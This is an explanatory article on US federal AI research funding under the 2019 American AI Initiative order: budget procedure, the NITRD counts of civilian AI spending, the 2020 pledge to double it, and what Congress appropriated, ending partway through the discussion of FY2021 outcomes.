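# The American AI Initiative and federal AI research funding: the 2019 order, the pledge to double, and what Congress paid for

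## The February 2019 order and the complaint that it brought no money

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds federal agencies and doesn't require a vote in Congress. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in developing and using artificial intelligence. The initiative covered research and development (R&D), access to federal data and computers, regulation and technical standards, the training of workers, and the protection of American technology from rival states. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of officials from the science, defence and budget agencies, was responsible for coordinating it.

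The White House's press release of the same day, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists investment in research first among the Initiative's five areas. Neither the release nor the order contains a dollar figure. The president directs the agencies that fund research, but Congress supplies their money, which affects how much the missing figure matters.

### How research money moves

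The federal government has no single research budget. Each agency plans its research as part of its own budget, and the federal R&D total is a sum that officials work out afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). (The Service is the office that writes briefings for members of Congress.)

Budget planning starts more than a year before agencies receive the money. In summer, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, send agencies a joint memo on R&D priorities. The memo sets no specific funding targets, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted of the FY 2020 guidance in *The Trump administration issues its R&D budget priorities for FY 2020* (2018). Agencies then send their proposals to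 OMB in early autumn, four or five months before the president's budget is due, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*. OMB staff review the proposals and return the office's decisions, a step known as passback. Agencies can appeal these decisions to OMB's director and sometimes to the president.

The result is the **request**, the amount that the president asks Congress to provide in the budget. Congress may provide all of it, some of it or none.

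*Key Terms Related to Defense Spending* distinguishes two steps in Congress's funding process, authorization and then appropriation. An **authorization** is a law that permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but the agency cannot draw on the Treasury until Congress also passes an appropriation. The **enacted** figure is the agencies' estimate of the amount available to a programme under the appropriations laws. It is an estimate because a single line in an appropriations law often covers both research and other work, and the research share becomes clear only once the agency has divided up the money. The **actual** figure is what agencies report after the year ends. These figures are all for a fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends.

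A budget request can look like a rise or a cut depending on which year it is compared with. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research across agencies, reported an actual figure of $5.31 billion for FY2018 and an estimate of $5.70 billion for FY2019. The FY2020 request of $5.51 billion was nearly 4% above the last completed year and more than 3% below the current one.

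### What section 4 requires

Section 4 of the order deals with research money. It applies to agencies that perform or fund R&D and that the Select Committee's co-chairs have picked to carry out the Initiative.

Under subsection (a), the heads of these agencies "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to each agency's mission, consistent with the law, and in line with the OMB and OSTP priorities memos. "Shall" makes this a duty, but only a duty to consider. Starting with FY2020, agency heads must also take the priority into account when they develop budget proposals and plan the use of funds. For 2019, which was already under way, they had only to consider administrative steps that would increase the focus on AI.

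Subsection (b) is the closest the order comes to providing money. It requires agency heads to budget "an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", but it sets no dollar amount, minimum share of an agency's research, floor under existing spending or target for growth, and it does not define "appropriate". In practice OMB would decide what was appropriate at passback, and it could reject a large increase for AI, since section 10 leaves its budget powers unchanged.

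The reporting duties in the same subsection are much more exact. Each year, after the president's budget request goes to Congress, agency heads must send the directors of OMB and OSTP their plans for carrying out the priority. Within 90 days of the enactment of their appropriations, they must also identify the programmes to which the priority applies and estimate how much they will spend on each. Both reports go through NITRD. Trump signed the FY2020 appropriations on 20 December 2019, so the first full round was due by 19 March 2020. Subsection (c) also requires agency heads to explore collaboration with companies, universities, states and foreign partners, again only where appropriate.

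Section 10 requires agencies to carry out the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with whatever money Congress has given them. The Antideficiency Act already limited them in this way. Protect Democracy's *Using OMB's apportionment website* summarizes the act as forbidding agencies to commit money before Congress has appropriated it or beyond the amount appropriated. Section 10 also rules out any right that a court could enforce against the government, so a university that thought an agency's AI budget too small could not use the order to challenge it in court.

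The firm obligations in section 4 are therefore mostly procedural. An agency could keep its AI spending flat and still comply fully, as long as it considered AI as a priority, decided how much to spend on it and reported the amount.

Section 4 instructs agencies on the mix of research they fund, which can change without new money. Appropriations often cover many kinds of research in one line, so agency heads have real latitude over which projects they fund, and a priority from the president can move grants from one field to another. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, made the related point in *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that a government may spend the right total on research but spend it on the wrong mix of technologies.

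The same latitude lets agencies relabel existing work as AI. For *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Bloomberg Government analyst Chris Cornillie searched the Pentagon's FY2020 research request for AI terms and found 346 matching activities. Of these, 254 had carried over from the year before, and more than 70 of those 254 had shown no recognizable AI component in the FY2019 request. Cornillie allowed that some may really have added machine learning to older work. But nothing in section 4 prevents an agency from showing an "appropriate" amount for AI by redescribing what it already does.

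### A priority that agencies already had

The White House listed AI among its research priorities before the order. The first Trump memo, Mulvaney and Kratsios's *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2017), listed machine learning and autonomous systems among the emerging technologies that deserved more basic research, though it did not use the phrase "artificial intelligence". It also encouraged agencies to focus on "budget neutral" investments.

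A year later AI shared a heading with quantum information science and strategic computing. Mulvaney and Kratsios told agencies in *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2018) to invest in fundamental and applied AI research, and they listed AI again under military research and manufacturing. They signed that memo on 31 July 2018, more than six months before the order. Section 4 of the order added little to the memo's instructions about what to favour in the FY2020 budget, but the order did add the president's signature, the duty to budget an identifiable amount and the yearly reports.

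The order also came late for the first budget it named. On the usual calendar, agencies had sent OMB their FY2020 proposals in the autumn of 2018. A government shutdown and the late completion of the FY2019 appropriations then delayed the president's request, which reached Congress on 11 March 2019, four weeks after the order. That left time for late changes to the figures but hardly for a new round of proposals. The FY2021 budget was the first that agencies could prepare under the order from the beginning. In the priorities memo for that budget, *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2019), Vought and Droegemeier told agencies to favour AI research consistent with the order. Even then the change of direction was slight. The American Institute of Physics noted that many of the memo's priorities restated or elaborated on those of the year before.

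The FY2020 request did contain a number. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have provided about $850 million for the Initiative, spread over the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Science Foundation. This was the first time that the White House had published a combined figure for civilian AI research, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with, and nobody outside government could tell whether $850 million was an increase. (A fuller count in September 2019 came to $973.5 million.)

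In the rest of the request, the president proposed to shrink the research budgets in which agencies were to give AI a higher priority. Research funding would have fallen from its FY2018 level by 15.8% at the Department of Energy and by 9.0% at the National Science Foundation. The parent departments of the two other institutes also faced cuts. Without the Defense Department, the Service's totals would have fallen from $83.4 billion to $74.6 billion, or about 10%.

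### The critics of February 2019

Most of the experts reporters called that week liked the idea of the order but complained about the money. Erik Brynjolfsson, then a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was troubled by the lack of specifics. He told the Associated Press, in a story that ran on Fox Business as *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, that American AI research led the world but other countries, especially China, were investing more aggressively and closing the gap. Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, said in Cornillie's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, said in its *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order* that without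 additional funding the Initiative "likely will fall flat".

Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University told Vanian, in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (2019), that researchers look for specific sums in a government's AI plans because the sums are a sign of whether grants may follow. A laboratory deciding whether to hire can learn much less from an order to "prioritize."

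Gregory C. Allen of the Center for a New American Security read the order more generously, as a demand that agencies tell the White House what they would do about AI and what resources they would need. On that view, the sums would come later, and February was too early to complain. The reporting duties in section 4 fit this reading fairly well. The $850 million figure does not show which reading is right, because it had no baseline.

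The critics, and the reporters who quoted them, repeatedly cited what other governments had promised. These comparisons are less reliable than they appear. The most widely repeated figure was China's $150 billion. Brookings presented it as money China was committing over the next decade, and compared it with about $1.1 billion a year of unclassified American spending. Vanian described the same figure as the size of the AI industry that China hoped to have by 2030, and a target for the size of an industry can't be compared with public spending. Local pledges in China are harder to dismiss. In *On AI, Trump orders all hands on deck* (2019), Axios put the commitments of Shanghai and Tianjin at about $15 billion each, but warned that exact numbers were hard to find.

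The European pledges were smaller. France had promised nearly $1.85 billion by 2022, and Britain $1.3 billion over several years. Spread over four years, the French pledge is less than half a billion dollars a year. The American civilian request for FY2020 was $850 million, and Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's AI research at about $1.9 billion in the FY2019 request. The French effort was smaller in dollars but larger in proportion to France's economy, which is roughly an eighth the size of America's.

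Nobody in February 2019 could have properly compared American and foreign government spending on AI, because there was no American figure. Most civilian agencies had not mentioned AI in their FY2019 budget requests, Cornillie told Axios. The foreign figures support the complaint that other governments had attached sums to their AI strategies and the Trump administration had not, but they do not show that the United States was being outspent, except perhaps by China.

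### "The purview of Congress"

When Axios asked how the government would fund the Initiative, a senior administration official replied that funding was up to Congress. The Associated Press got the same reply.

This is legally correct. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and an executive order cannot create one, so the order itself could not bring new money.

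William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the White House can move existing money around, which is true within limits. An agency can choose among projects that its appropriation already covers, and section 4 of the order pushes it to do so, but it cannot spend beyond the appropriation or on purposes that Congress has not allowed. Shifting money this way also takes it from other research. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, a policy group in Washington, welcomed the order but told Federal News Network that the administration had to do more than reprogram existing funds and should ask Congress for significant increases.

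The official's reply does not answer Castro's point. Congress decides what to appropriate, but the president decides what to request, and OMB, which works for the president, settles each agency's figure before Congress sees it. Trump could have written a target into section 4, told OMB to protect a minimum for AI at passback, or announced that the next request would be larger. None of this would have bound Congress, but agencies would have known what "appropriate" meant, and researchers and legislators would have had a figure to judge the result against. The best evidence that this option was open is that the White House took it a year later, when Congress had the same power over appropriations. In February 2020, the White House's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries* set out a pledge to double civilian AI research by FY2022.

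## September 2019: the first count of civilian AI research spending

On 10 September 2019, NITRD released its first total for AI research at the civilian agencies, a request of $973.5 million for FY2020. This gave the government a starting figure for the pledge to double, which came five months later.

Congress created NITRD in 1991. By 2019 it had 24 member agencies, and more than 45 others took part in its work. The law requires it to send Congress a yearly budget supplement with the members' computing research budgets for the past, current and coming years. The supplement sorts this money by subject. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2019 Budget* (2018) had ten subject categories, including robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data, but none for AI, so any AI research in those budgets was counted under the other subjects.

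The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) added an eleventh category, for AI. The Council said it added the category because of the White House's focus on American leadership in AI, and it presented the AI total as a response to the order. It also narrowed an existing category, on how people interact with computers, to avoid overlap with the new one.

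NITRD's supplement only reported the $973.5 million, which was already in the budget that Trump had sent to Congress in March. Some readers mistook the document for a request for more money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told its newsletter's subscribers that the administration had submitted a "supplemental request" for that amount. In American budgeting, a supplemental request is a request to Congress for extra funds outside the normal cycle.

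### What counts as AI research

AI research spending is hard to count because much AI work happens inside projects on other subjects. To get a full count, NITRD and the agencies added up two kinds of spending, which NITRD later named core AI and the AI crosscut. Core AI is spending on research whose main subject is AI, and agencies report it in the new category. The AI crosscut is spending on AI work inside projects with another main subject, and it stays in the category for that subject.

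The supplement counts general methods for machine vision, which let a computer interpret images, as core AI, for example, but puts a robot that uses machine vision under robotics. Research on flaws unique to AI systems, such as ways to exploit an AI system's goals, is core AI, while AI that helps with ordinary cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity. Chips designed for neural networks are core AI, but general research on brain-like computing goes under advanced computing systems.

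For FY2020, core AI came to $654.4 million and the crosscut to $319.1 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF) accounted for half of the combined total.

| Agency, FY2020 request ($ million) | Core AI | AI crosscut | Full AI count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 245.6 | 242.0 | 487.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 202.5 | 0.0 | 202.5 |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 71.0 | 48.5 | 119.5 |
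| Food and Drug Administration | 38.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Energy Department, Office of Fossil Energy | 37.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 20.3 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| All others | 39.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 |
| Total | 654.4 | 319.1 | 973.5 |

The National Science Foundation, for example, reported $245.6 million in the AI category and nearly as much AI spending across the other ten. The largest amounts in those ten were $44.0 million in large-scale data, $43.8 million in robotics, $38.9 million in networked physical systems (such as smart power grids) and $31.5 million in human interaction with computers. The smallest was $5.2 million in software.

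The supplement's other main table gives each agency's full computing research budget, so readers can calculate what share of each category the foundation counted as AI. The share was about 6% for networking and about a quarter for large-scale data. The foundation requested $43.8 million for robotics and counted all of it as AI.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requested $241.9 million for robotics but counted none of it as AI, and it reported no crosscut at all. The published examples show which category a project belongs in, but not how much of a mixed project to count as AI, and NSF and NIH, two of the largest funders, evidently decided that differently. Had NIH treated its robotics as NSF did, the national total would have been about $1.2 billion, a quarter higher, for the same research.

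The September total of $973.5 million is higher than the $850 million that the White House had published in March for four agencies. Those four agencies account for about $876 million of the September total. Most of the difference comes from agencies that the March figure left out, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Did the request favour AI?

Agencies had no crosscut figures for earlier years, so only core AI can be compared across years. The supplement lists core AI at $560.3 million in FY2018 (actual), $644.2 million in FY2019 (estimate) and $654.4 million in the FY2020 request. The request was $10.2 million, or 1.6%, above the FY2019 estimate.

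That can be read as protection for AI. The request would have cut NITRD research as a whole by about 3.4%, and that total understates the cuts elsewhere because it includes military research, which would have grown. Outside the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, computing research other than core AI would have fallen by 6.6%. At NSF, AI was the only one of the eleven categories that would have risen.

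The funding can also be read as flat, because the 1.6% increase was slightly below inflation, which was about 2% a year by the Congressional Research Service's adjustment. Nearly nine-tenths of the growth since FY2018 had come in FY2019. Congress finished that year's appropriations four days after Trump signed the order, so the order can't have had much effect on that growth.

Both readings are accurate, and the agency figures show why the total changed so little. Core AI funding at the Energy Department would have risen from $72.5 million to $108.0 million, mainly through the Office of Science, which planned work on the foundations of AI for scientific use. At NIH, the second-largest funder, it would have fallen from $236.7 million to $202.5 million, almost canceling the Energy Department's gain. The Council wrote that NIH was giving higher priority to AI, but its own table shows that NIH's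 core AI funding would have fallen by 14.4%, about the same as the 14.5% cut to its computing research as a whole. NSF and the Energy Department did give AI the priority that the order asked for in this request.

### How firm the figures are

A change of $10 million is smaller than the uncertainty in the data, since agencies classify their own projects. *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's FY2020 budget request, lists $193.9 million for core AI that year. The September supplement lists $245.6 million for the same agency and year. The two documents' figures for FY2018 also differ, by $46 million. That year was already over, so the difference must come from what the foundation chose to count rather than from a change of plan.

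The FY2019 figures changed further when NITRD published the actual amounts in the following year's supplement. NIH's core AI figure fell from an estimated $236.7 million to $52.0 million and its robotics figure from $280.0 million to $15.4 million, while its figure for large-scale data research rose from $31.1 million to $500.0 million. No agency changes its research that much within a year, so most of this must be relabelling. Core AI rose from $72.5 million to $134.5 million at the Energy Department and from $1.3 million to $45.1 million at the Agriculture Department. The total barely changed, from $644.2 million to $627.7 million, but only because large revisions in opposite directions offset each other.

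Then there is the military. The supplement has dashes where the AI figures for the Defense Department and DARPA should be, with a note that they "are not publicly available". Yet its list of key AI programmes includes DARPA's AI Next, which AIwire's *U.S. Non-Military AI Investments Near $1B* described as a multi-year effort worth $2 billion, and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. (Later counts include some defense offices.)

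Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, presented the count at a think-tank event, where he said that the Defense Department keeps its overall AI spending classified but that its visible programmes came to "nearly another $1 billion" (*Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*, 2019). The Department of Defense's *FY 2020 Budget Rollout Brief* lists a consistent figure of $927 million for AI and machine learning.

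Other methods give far larger sums. The 346 Pentagon activities that Cornillie found by keyword were worth $4 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" to the search raised the figure to more than $7.9 billion. These sums are surely too high as measures of AI research, because a keyword search counts the full cost of any activity whose description mentions AI. Still, estimates for the military half of the American total vary very widely, and Kratsios's is the lowest.

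### Had spending doubled?

Kratsios used the new number to argue that AI research had grown quickly under Trump. He told the audience that the government had spent $1 billion on AI research in 2016, including defense, and was now spending nearly that much without defense. A week later he went further, telling a Politico event that "In the course of three years, we have doubled – at minimum", according to MeriTalk.

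The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) puts the Defense Department's unclassified AI investment in FY2016 at just over $600 million. If the government spent $1 billion in all that year, the civilian agencies spent about $400 million, and $973.5 million is well over twice that.

The two civilian figures come from different counts. The supplement that Kratsios was presenting contains an explicit warning that its figures are "not comparable to any prior-year reports of AI investments", because the reporting process and the scope of AI were new. Earlier officials had counted research in "AI-related technologies", a phrase with no obvious boundary. FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI* reported their unclassified figure for 2015 as about $1.1 billion. The published figures don't show whether that older count was broader or narrower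 than NITRD's, so comparing them could overstate or understate the change. The new figure was also only a request, so Kratsios was comparing money spent in 2016 with money that Congress had not yet provided.

The supplement allows only one comparison under a single definition, and it suggests much slower growth. Core AI spending rose 17% between FY2018 and the FY2020 request, a pace at which it would take about nine years to double. Spending may have grown faster before FY2018 or in the crosscut, but there are no figures for either. The claim of doubling could therefore be true, but the government had no data that could establish it.

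Kratsios had better grounds for describing the count as a baseline for tracking future spending. Agencies had at least tried to use a common method, so later totals could be compared with this one, with allowance for the relabelling.

### "Not nearly enough"

Many people outside government took the first real figure mainly as confirmation that the effort was small. Mina Hanna, who chaired the AI policy committee of the engineers' association IEEE-USA, made this case in *Why we need to invest more in AI*, published in The Hill. Hanna doubted that less than $1 billion a year was enough to counter China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030. Hanna also argued that public research money attracts private money, citing OECD data in which each public dollar given to firms leads to about $1.70 of additional research. Private investment was going mostly into one approach, deep learning trained on large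 labelled datasets. Hanna thought that approach might reach its limits and wanted public money to support the basic research that could replace it.

Hanna's most striking statistic, that the $973 million was "one-sixth of one percent" of federal research spending, is wrong. The Congressional Research Service put the whole FY2020 research request at $134.1 billion, which makes the AI share about 0.7%, more than four times what Hanna claimed. The correction weakens the argument somewhat but doesn't refute it, since 0.7% is still a small share for a technology the White House had named a top priority.

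Nvidia and Intel, which sell hardware used for AI research, made the same complaint. Anthony Robbins, a vice president at Nvidia, told Federal News Network that a billion dollars was "not nearly enough", and pointed out that agencies had lost more than $47 billion to fraud, waste and improper payments in FY2018. That comparison shows how big the government is but has little bearing on how much AI research it should fund. Jackie Medecki of Intel argued more specifically that the private sector attracts researchers because it has the money, and that larger grants would let those who prefer universities stay there.

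The supplement counted AI research in a budget that was already before Congress, and the count added no new funding. This makes it hard to accept Robbins's other view, that the figure had ended the industry's fear that the order would be an unfunded mandate.

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, called the administration's figure "encouraging, but not nearly enough", according to VentureBeat's *Stanford institute calls for $120 billion investment in U.S. AI ecosystem*. They asked for $12 billion a year over ten years, and their own institute would have been an obvious candidate for some of the money. Research across disciplines would get $7 billion of the annual amount, about seven times the civilian total.

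Kratsios answered comparisons with China by pointing out that American figures cover a single year and only research. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that $973.5 million was enough. Hanna appealed for more funding to Congress, which still had to pass the FY2020 appropriations. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) estimated that Congress would probably give civilian computing research more than Trump had requested, because of that summer's budget agreement.

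## 2020: the pledge to double civilian AI research by fiscal year 2022

On 10 February 2020, Trump sent Congress his budget request for FY2021. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House promised to double federal spending on nondefense AI research by 2022. It made the same promise for quantum information science, the study of how to use the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale for computing, communication and measurement.

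The "2022" in the pledge meant fiscal year 2022, which would start in October 2021. The doubling was to start from the $973.5 million requested for FY2020. In February the White House described that figure only as a benchmark for later budgets, but in August it named it as the baseline for the doubling in a press release that appeared in AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020).

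Doubling $973.5 million gives a target of $1.947 billion. Axios' *Trump wants to double quantum, AI R&D budgets* rounded this to $2 billion or more and put the quantum target at $860 million.

A budget request is an odd baseline because it isn't actual spending, but in February 2020 the White House still had only the September 2019 count to use. Kratsios told reporters that the next count would take until summer because the analysis was "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies", according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*. Even the National Science Foundation, the largest funder, did not yet have its own figure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2021 request, has "TBD" in its FY2020 column. By August the agencies had finished their estimates of enacted spending, but the White House kept the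 old baseline.

### What the agencies would have received

The White House listed proposals for four civilian agencies in February. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) gave the full count in August.

| Full AI count ($ million) | FY2020 request (the baseline) | FY2020 enacted | FY2021 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 487.6 | 509.7 | 831.2 |
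| National Institutes of Health | 202.5 | 193.9 | 176.8 |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 119.5 | 71.0 | 124.5 |
| Energy Department, other offices | 42.9 | 100.8 | 49.9 |
| Agriculture Department | 4.4 | 54.9 | 129.6 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.8 | 27.6 | 52.7 |
| All others | 92.8 | 160.4 | 137.8 |
| Total | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | 1,502.5 |

Most of the new money was for the National Science Foundation. The White House fact sheet put the foundation's AI research at "more than $830 million", over 70% above the FY2020 request. Federal News Network reported more than $850 million and an increase of nearly 70%, but $850 million would be a rise of 74%. The fact sheet's figure is correct and matches NITRD's $831.2 million. The foundation's own chapter has a higher total, $868.1 million, because it includes $37.6 million for the education directorate.

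Part of the increase would pay for multi-university research institutes. The foundation planned up to six for FY2020, at up to $20 million each over five years, and more in FY2021. It also planned to spend much more on AI outside computer science. AI funding in its mathematics and physical sciences directorate would rise from $23.5 million in FY2019 to $87.3 million, and in biology it would triple. The totals don't show how much of this money was for new work and how much was for existing work relabeled as AI.

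The White House proposed $100 million in competitive Agriculture Department grants for advanced farming technology, "including AI", but that wording doesn't specify AI's share. NITRD counted $111.7 million of AI research at the institute that runs the grants, up from $36.2 million enacted for FY2020, so it seems to have counted most or all of the $100 million as AI research.

At the National Institutes of Health, the White House wanted to put $50 million into new studies of chronic disease that would use AI or similar methods, but the agency's total AI funding would have fallen by $17.1 million from the enacted level. If all of the $50 million counted as AI, the agency's other AI research would have had to shrink by about $67 million.

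### The Energy Department's extra $54 million

The White House advertised a $54 million increase in AI research at the Energy Department's Office of Science, to $125 million. That implies a starting point of $71 million, which matches only the core AI portion of the office's FY2020 request in the September 2019 count. The full request was $119.5 million, including $48.5 million classed as crosscut. Measured from that total, the increase was about $5.5 million.

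The mistake is probably in the 2019 count. In the original FY2020 budget, the Office of Management and Budget listed $71 million for AI and machine learning at the office. NITRD's August 2020 table gives the same $71.0 million as the office's full FY2020 count, divided into $26.0 million of core AI and $45.0 million of crosscut. *FY21 Budget Request* (Peterson 2020), an analysis for the American Institute of Physics, likewise describes AI funding rising from $71 million to $125 million across all six of the office's research programmes. Most likely, the office entered its whole AI budget as core AI in 2019 and then entered the crosscut part again.

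If so, the $54 million increase was real and the national baseline was about 5% too high. Without the duplicate, the FY2020 request was about $925 million, and doubling it would take $1.85 billion. The White House held itself to the higher figure, so the error made the pledge slightly harder to keep.

### How far the request went towards doubling

The FY2021 request was $1,502.5 million, with $912.0 million for core AI and $590.5 million for crosscut AI. This was 54.3% above the FY2020 request and 34.4% above the FY2020 enacted level. NITRD published both percentages but used only the larger one when discussing the pledge.

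Even if Congress provided the whole FY2021 request, spending would have to rise by another $444.5 million, or about 30%, in FY2022 to reach $1.947 billion. Doubling the enacted FY2020 level would have required about $2.24 billion, a 49% rise over the FY2021 request. The White House lowered the target by about $290 million by doubling the FY2020 request instead. It also counted toward the pledge a 15% increase over that request, which Congress had already provided in appropriations that Trump signed seven weeks before he made the pledge.

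Agencies reported spending $1,114.6 million on AI research in FY2019, more than the enacted FY2020 total that was supposed to double. That included $170.2 million from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy technology. ARPA-E then reported no AI research for FY2020, although Congress had raised its budget from $366 million to $425 million. It is more likely that the agency had not yet assigned its FY2020 money to subjects than that it had stopped funding AI. If so, the enacted total used as the baseline is too low.

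The count also covered more offices than before. Offices with no entry in the September 2019 table account for about $113 million of the enacted total and about $61 million of the FY2021 request. The offices that dropped out had accounted for less than $14 million. Some of the added research was not new. The Agricultural Research Service, for instance, was absent from the baseline but reported $18.1 million of AI research for FY2019. Another addition, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), looks out of place in a nondefense total. It maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020) classifies its whole budget as defense. NITRD excluded only the Defense Department and DARPA, so the NNSA's $25.6 million counted towards the doubling.

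Funding for quantum research was closer to doubling. In August, the White House reported $435 million requested for FY2020, $579 million enacted for that year and $699 million requested for FY2021. The FY2021 request was 61% above the FY2020 request used as the baseline, so doubling by FY2022 required a further rise of about 24%. The baseline included some Defense Department money, although the White House called the total nondefense.

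A companion report from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary*, described the administration as "well on its way" to doubling. For AI, this was true of the funding the president had requested. But the funding Congress had provided was 15% above the baseline, and much of that difference came from offices newly included in the count. The last step depended on the FY2022 budget, which the White House would not send to Congress until after the November 2020 election.

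### Cuts to other research

The same budget would have cut federal R&D overall. It requested $142.2 billion, which the White House presented as a 6% increase over the president's previous budget. IEEE-USA called it a cut of 8.8%, or $13.8 billion, from the roughly $156 billion Congress had approved for FY2020.

Both figures are correct. As Nextgov's *WH budget shifts R&D focus to quantum, AI* (2020) explained, the White House compared the request with its own FY2020 proposal, which contained even deeper cuts and which Congress had rejected. The AI pledge used the same baseline, which made its increase look larger, but for research as a whole that baseline made a cut look like an increase. The enacted level is the better comparison because laboratories were working with that money and would have lost some of it.

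IEEE-USA listed proposed cuts of 7% at the National Institutes of Health, 17% at the Energy Department's Office of Science and 31% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Spending on research facilities would have dropped by nearly 40%. Within the Office of Science, fusion research would have lost 37% of its funding, while advanced computing would have gained slightly.

The budget would also have cut AI research in offices the administration wanted to shrink or close. The Energy Department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy would have lost 74% of its budget, and its AI research would have fallen from $63.2 million to $4.3 million. Trump also proposed abolishing ARPA-E, which had reported more AI research in FY2019 than any other civilian agency except the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

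Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security welcomed the money for AI but told Vanian (2020), in *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending*, that putting all the money behind AI and quantum science was "rolling the dice". The two fields made up about 1.5% of the research request, so "all" was an exaggeration. Rasser asked about biotechnology and genomics, and was especially worried about a cut to health research during the coronavirus epidemic. Darrell West of Brookings, who had warned in 2019 that the Initiative would fall flat without funding, called the plan "a step in the right direction". He thought AI would drive progress in other fields, but also worried about a budget in which "one hand gives while the other hand takes away".

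Across the government, the request took very little from other science to fund AI. Compared with enacted levels, it added $384 million for AI and $120 million for quantum research, which together equal less than 4% of the $13.8 billion cut, so dropping both increases would hardly have helped other fields. At the National Science Foundation, however, the increase for AI would have come directly at the expense of other research. The foundation's research funding would have fallen by $424 million while its AI research rose by $321.5 million, so its other research would have lost about $745 million, or 12%.

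Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the choice on a call with reporters on the day of the request. He said the administration was "placing our money on things that are extremely important" and suggested that companies and universities could do more in lower-priority areas. At a House hearing on 27 February, Representative Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, countered that the government had created ARPA-E because "there are things that the private sector won't invest in".

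Lipinski had the better argument. Technology companies were already spending billions of dollars a year on AI, and they had much less reason to pay for fusion physics or environmental monitoring. Sridhar Tayur, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who supported the AI increase, told Vanian that the companies' AI research served their business models and wasn't fundamental. That is a good reason to fund AI research publicly, but it applies at least as strongly to fields where companies do little research. Universities could not easily fill the gap either, because they depend heavily on the federal grants that the budget would have cut.

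Few observers expected the cuts to survive. Peterson noted that Congress had raised the Office of Science's budget by 30% since FY2017 despite the administration's proposals to cut it. According to the Computing Research Association's *Department of Energy FY 2021 Request* (2020), Congress was unlikely to take the proposed budget seriously. But Congress could ignore the president's proposed increases for AI as well as his cuts.

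### Larger proposals

In June 2020 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that spending on nondefense AI research grow tenfold, from about $1 billion in FY2020 to $10 billion a year by 2030, according to Lewis-Burke's *PCAST issues recommendations to grow research and workforce opportunities*. But steady growth at that rate, about 26% a year, would have brought the total to roughly $1.6 billion in FY2022, less than the doubling Trump had pledged.

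The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up, went further after Trump left office. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), part of the plans accompanying its final report, the commission asked Congress to create a National Technology Foundation. Starting in FY2022, the foundation's budget would grow to about $20 billion a year by FY2026, covering other technologies as well as AI.

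## What Congress funded, and whether spending doubled

Congress never voted on the doubling. It appropriates money to agencies through broad accounts, hardly any of which are specifically for AI. The National Science Foundation, for example, gets most of its research money in a single account, which held about $6.9 billion in FY2021 and covered everything from astronomy to economics. The reports that accompany appropriations bills sometimes specify an amount for AI at a particular office, but agencies make most of the decisions about how much to spend on it.

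The "enacted" AI figures are therefore mostly the agencies' own estimates and can come late. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2022 Budget* (2021) gave the enacted figure for FY2021 in December 2021, two months after that year ended.

### What became of the FY2021 request

Congress rejected the cuts to science proposed in Trump's FY2021 budget. He had asked for $7.74 billion for the National Science Foundation and $5.84 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science. The appropriations he signed on 27 December 2020 provided $8.49 billion and $7.03 billion, slightly more than each had received the year before.

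The civilian AI total came out close to the request, at $1,534.4 million against $1,502.5 million. But the money was in different places.

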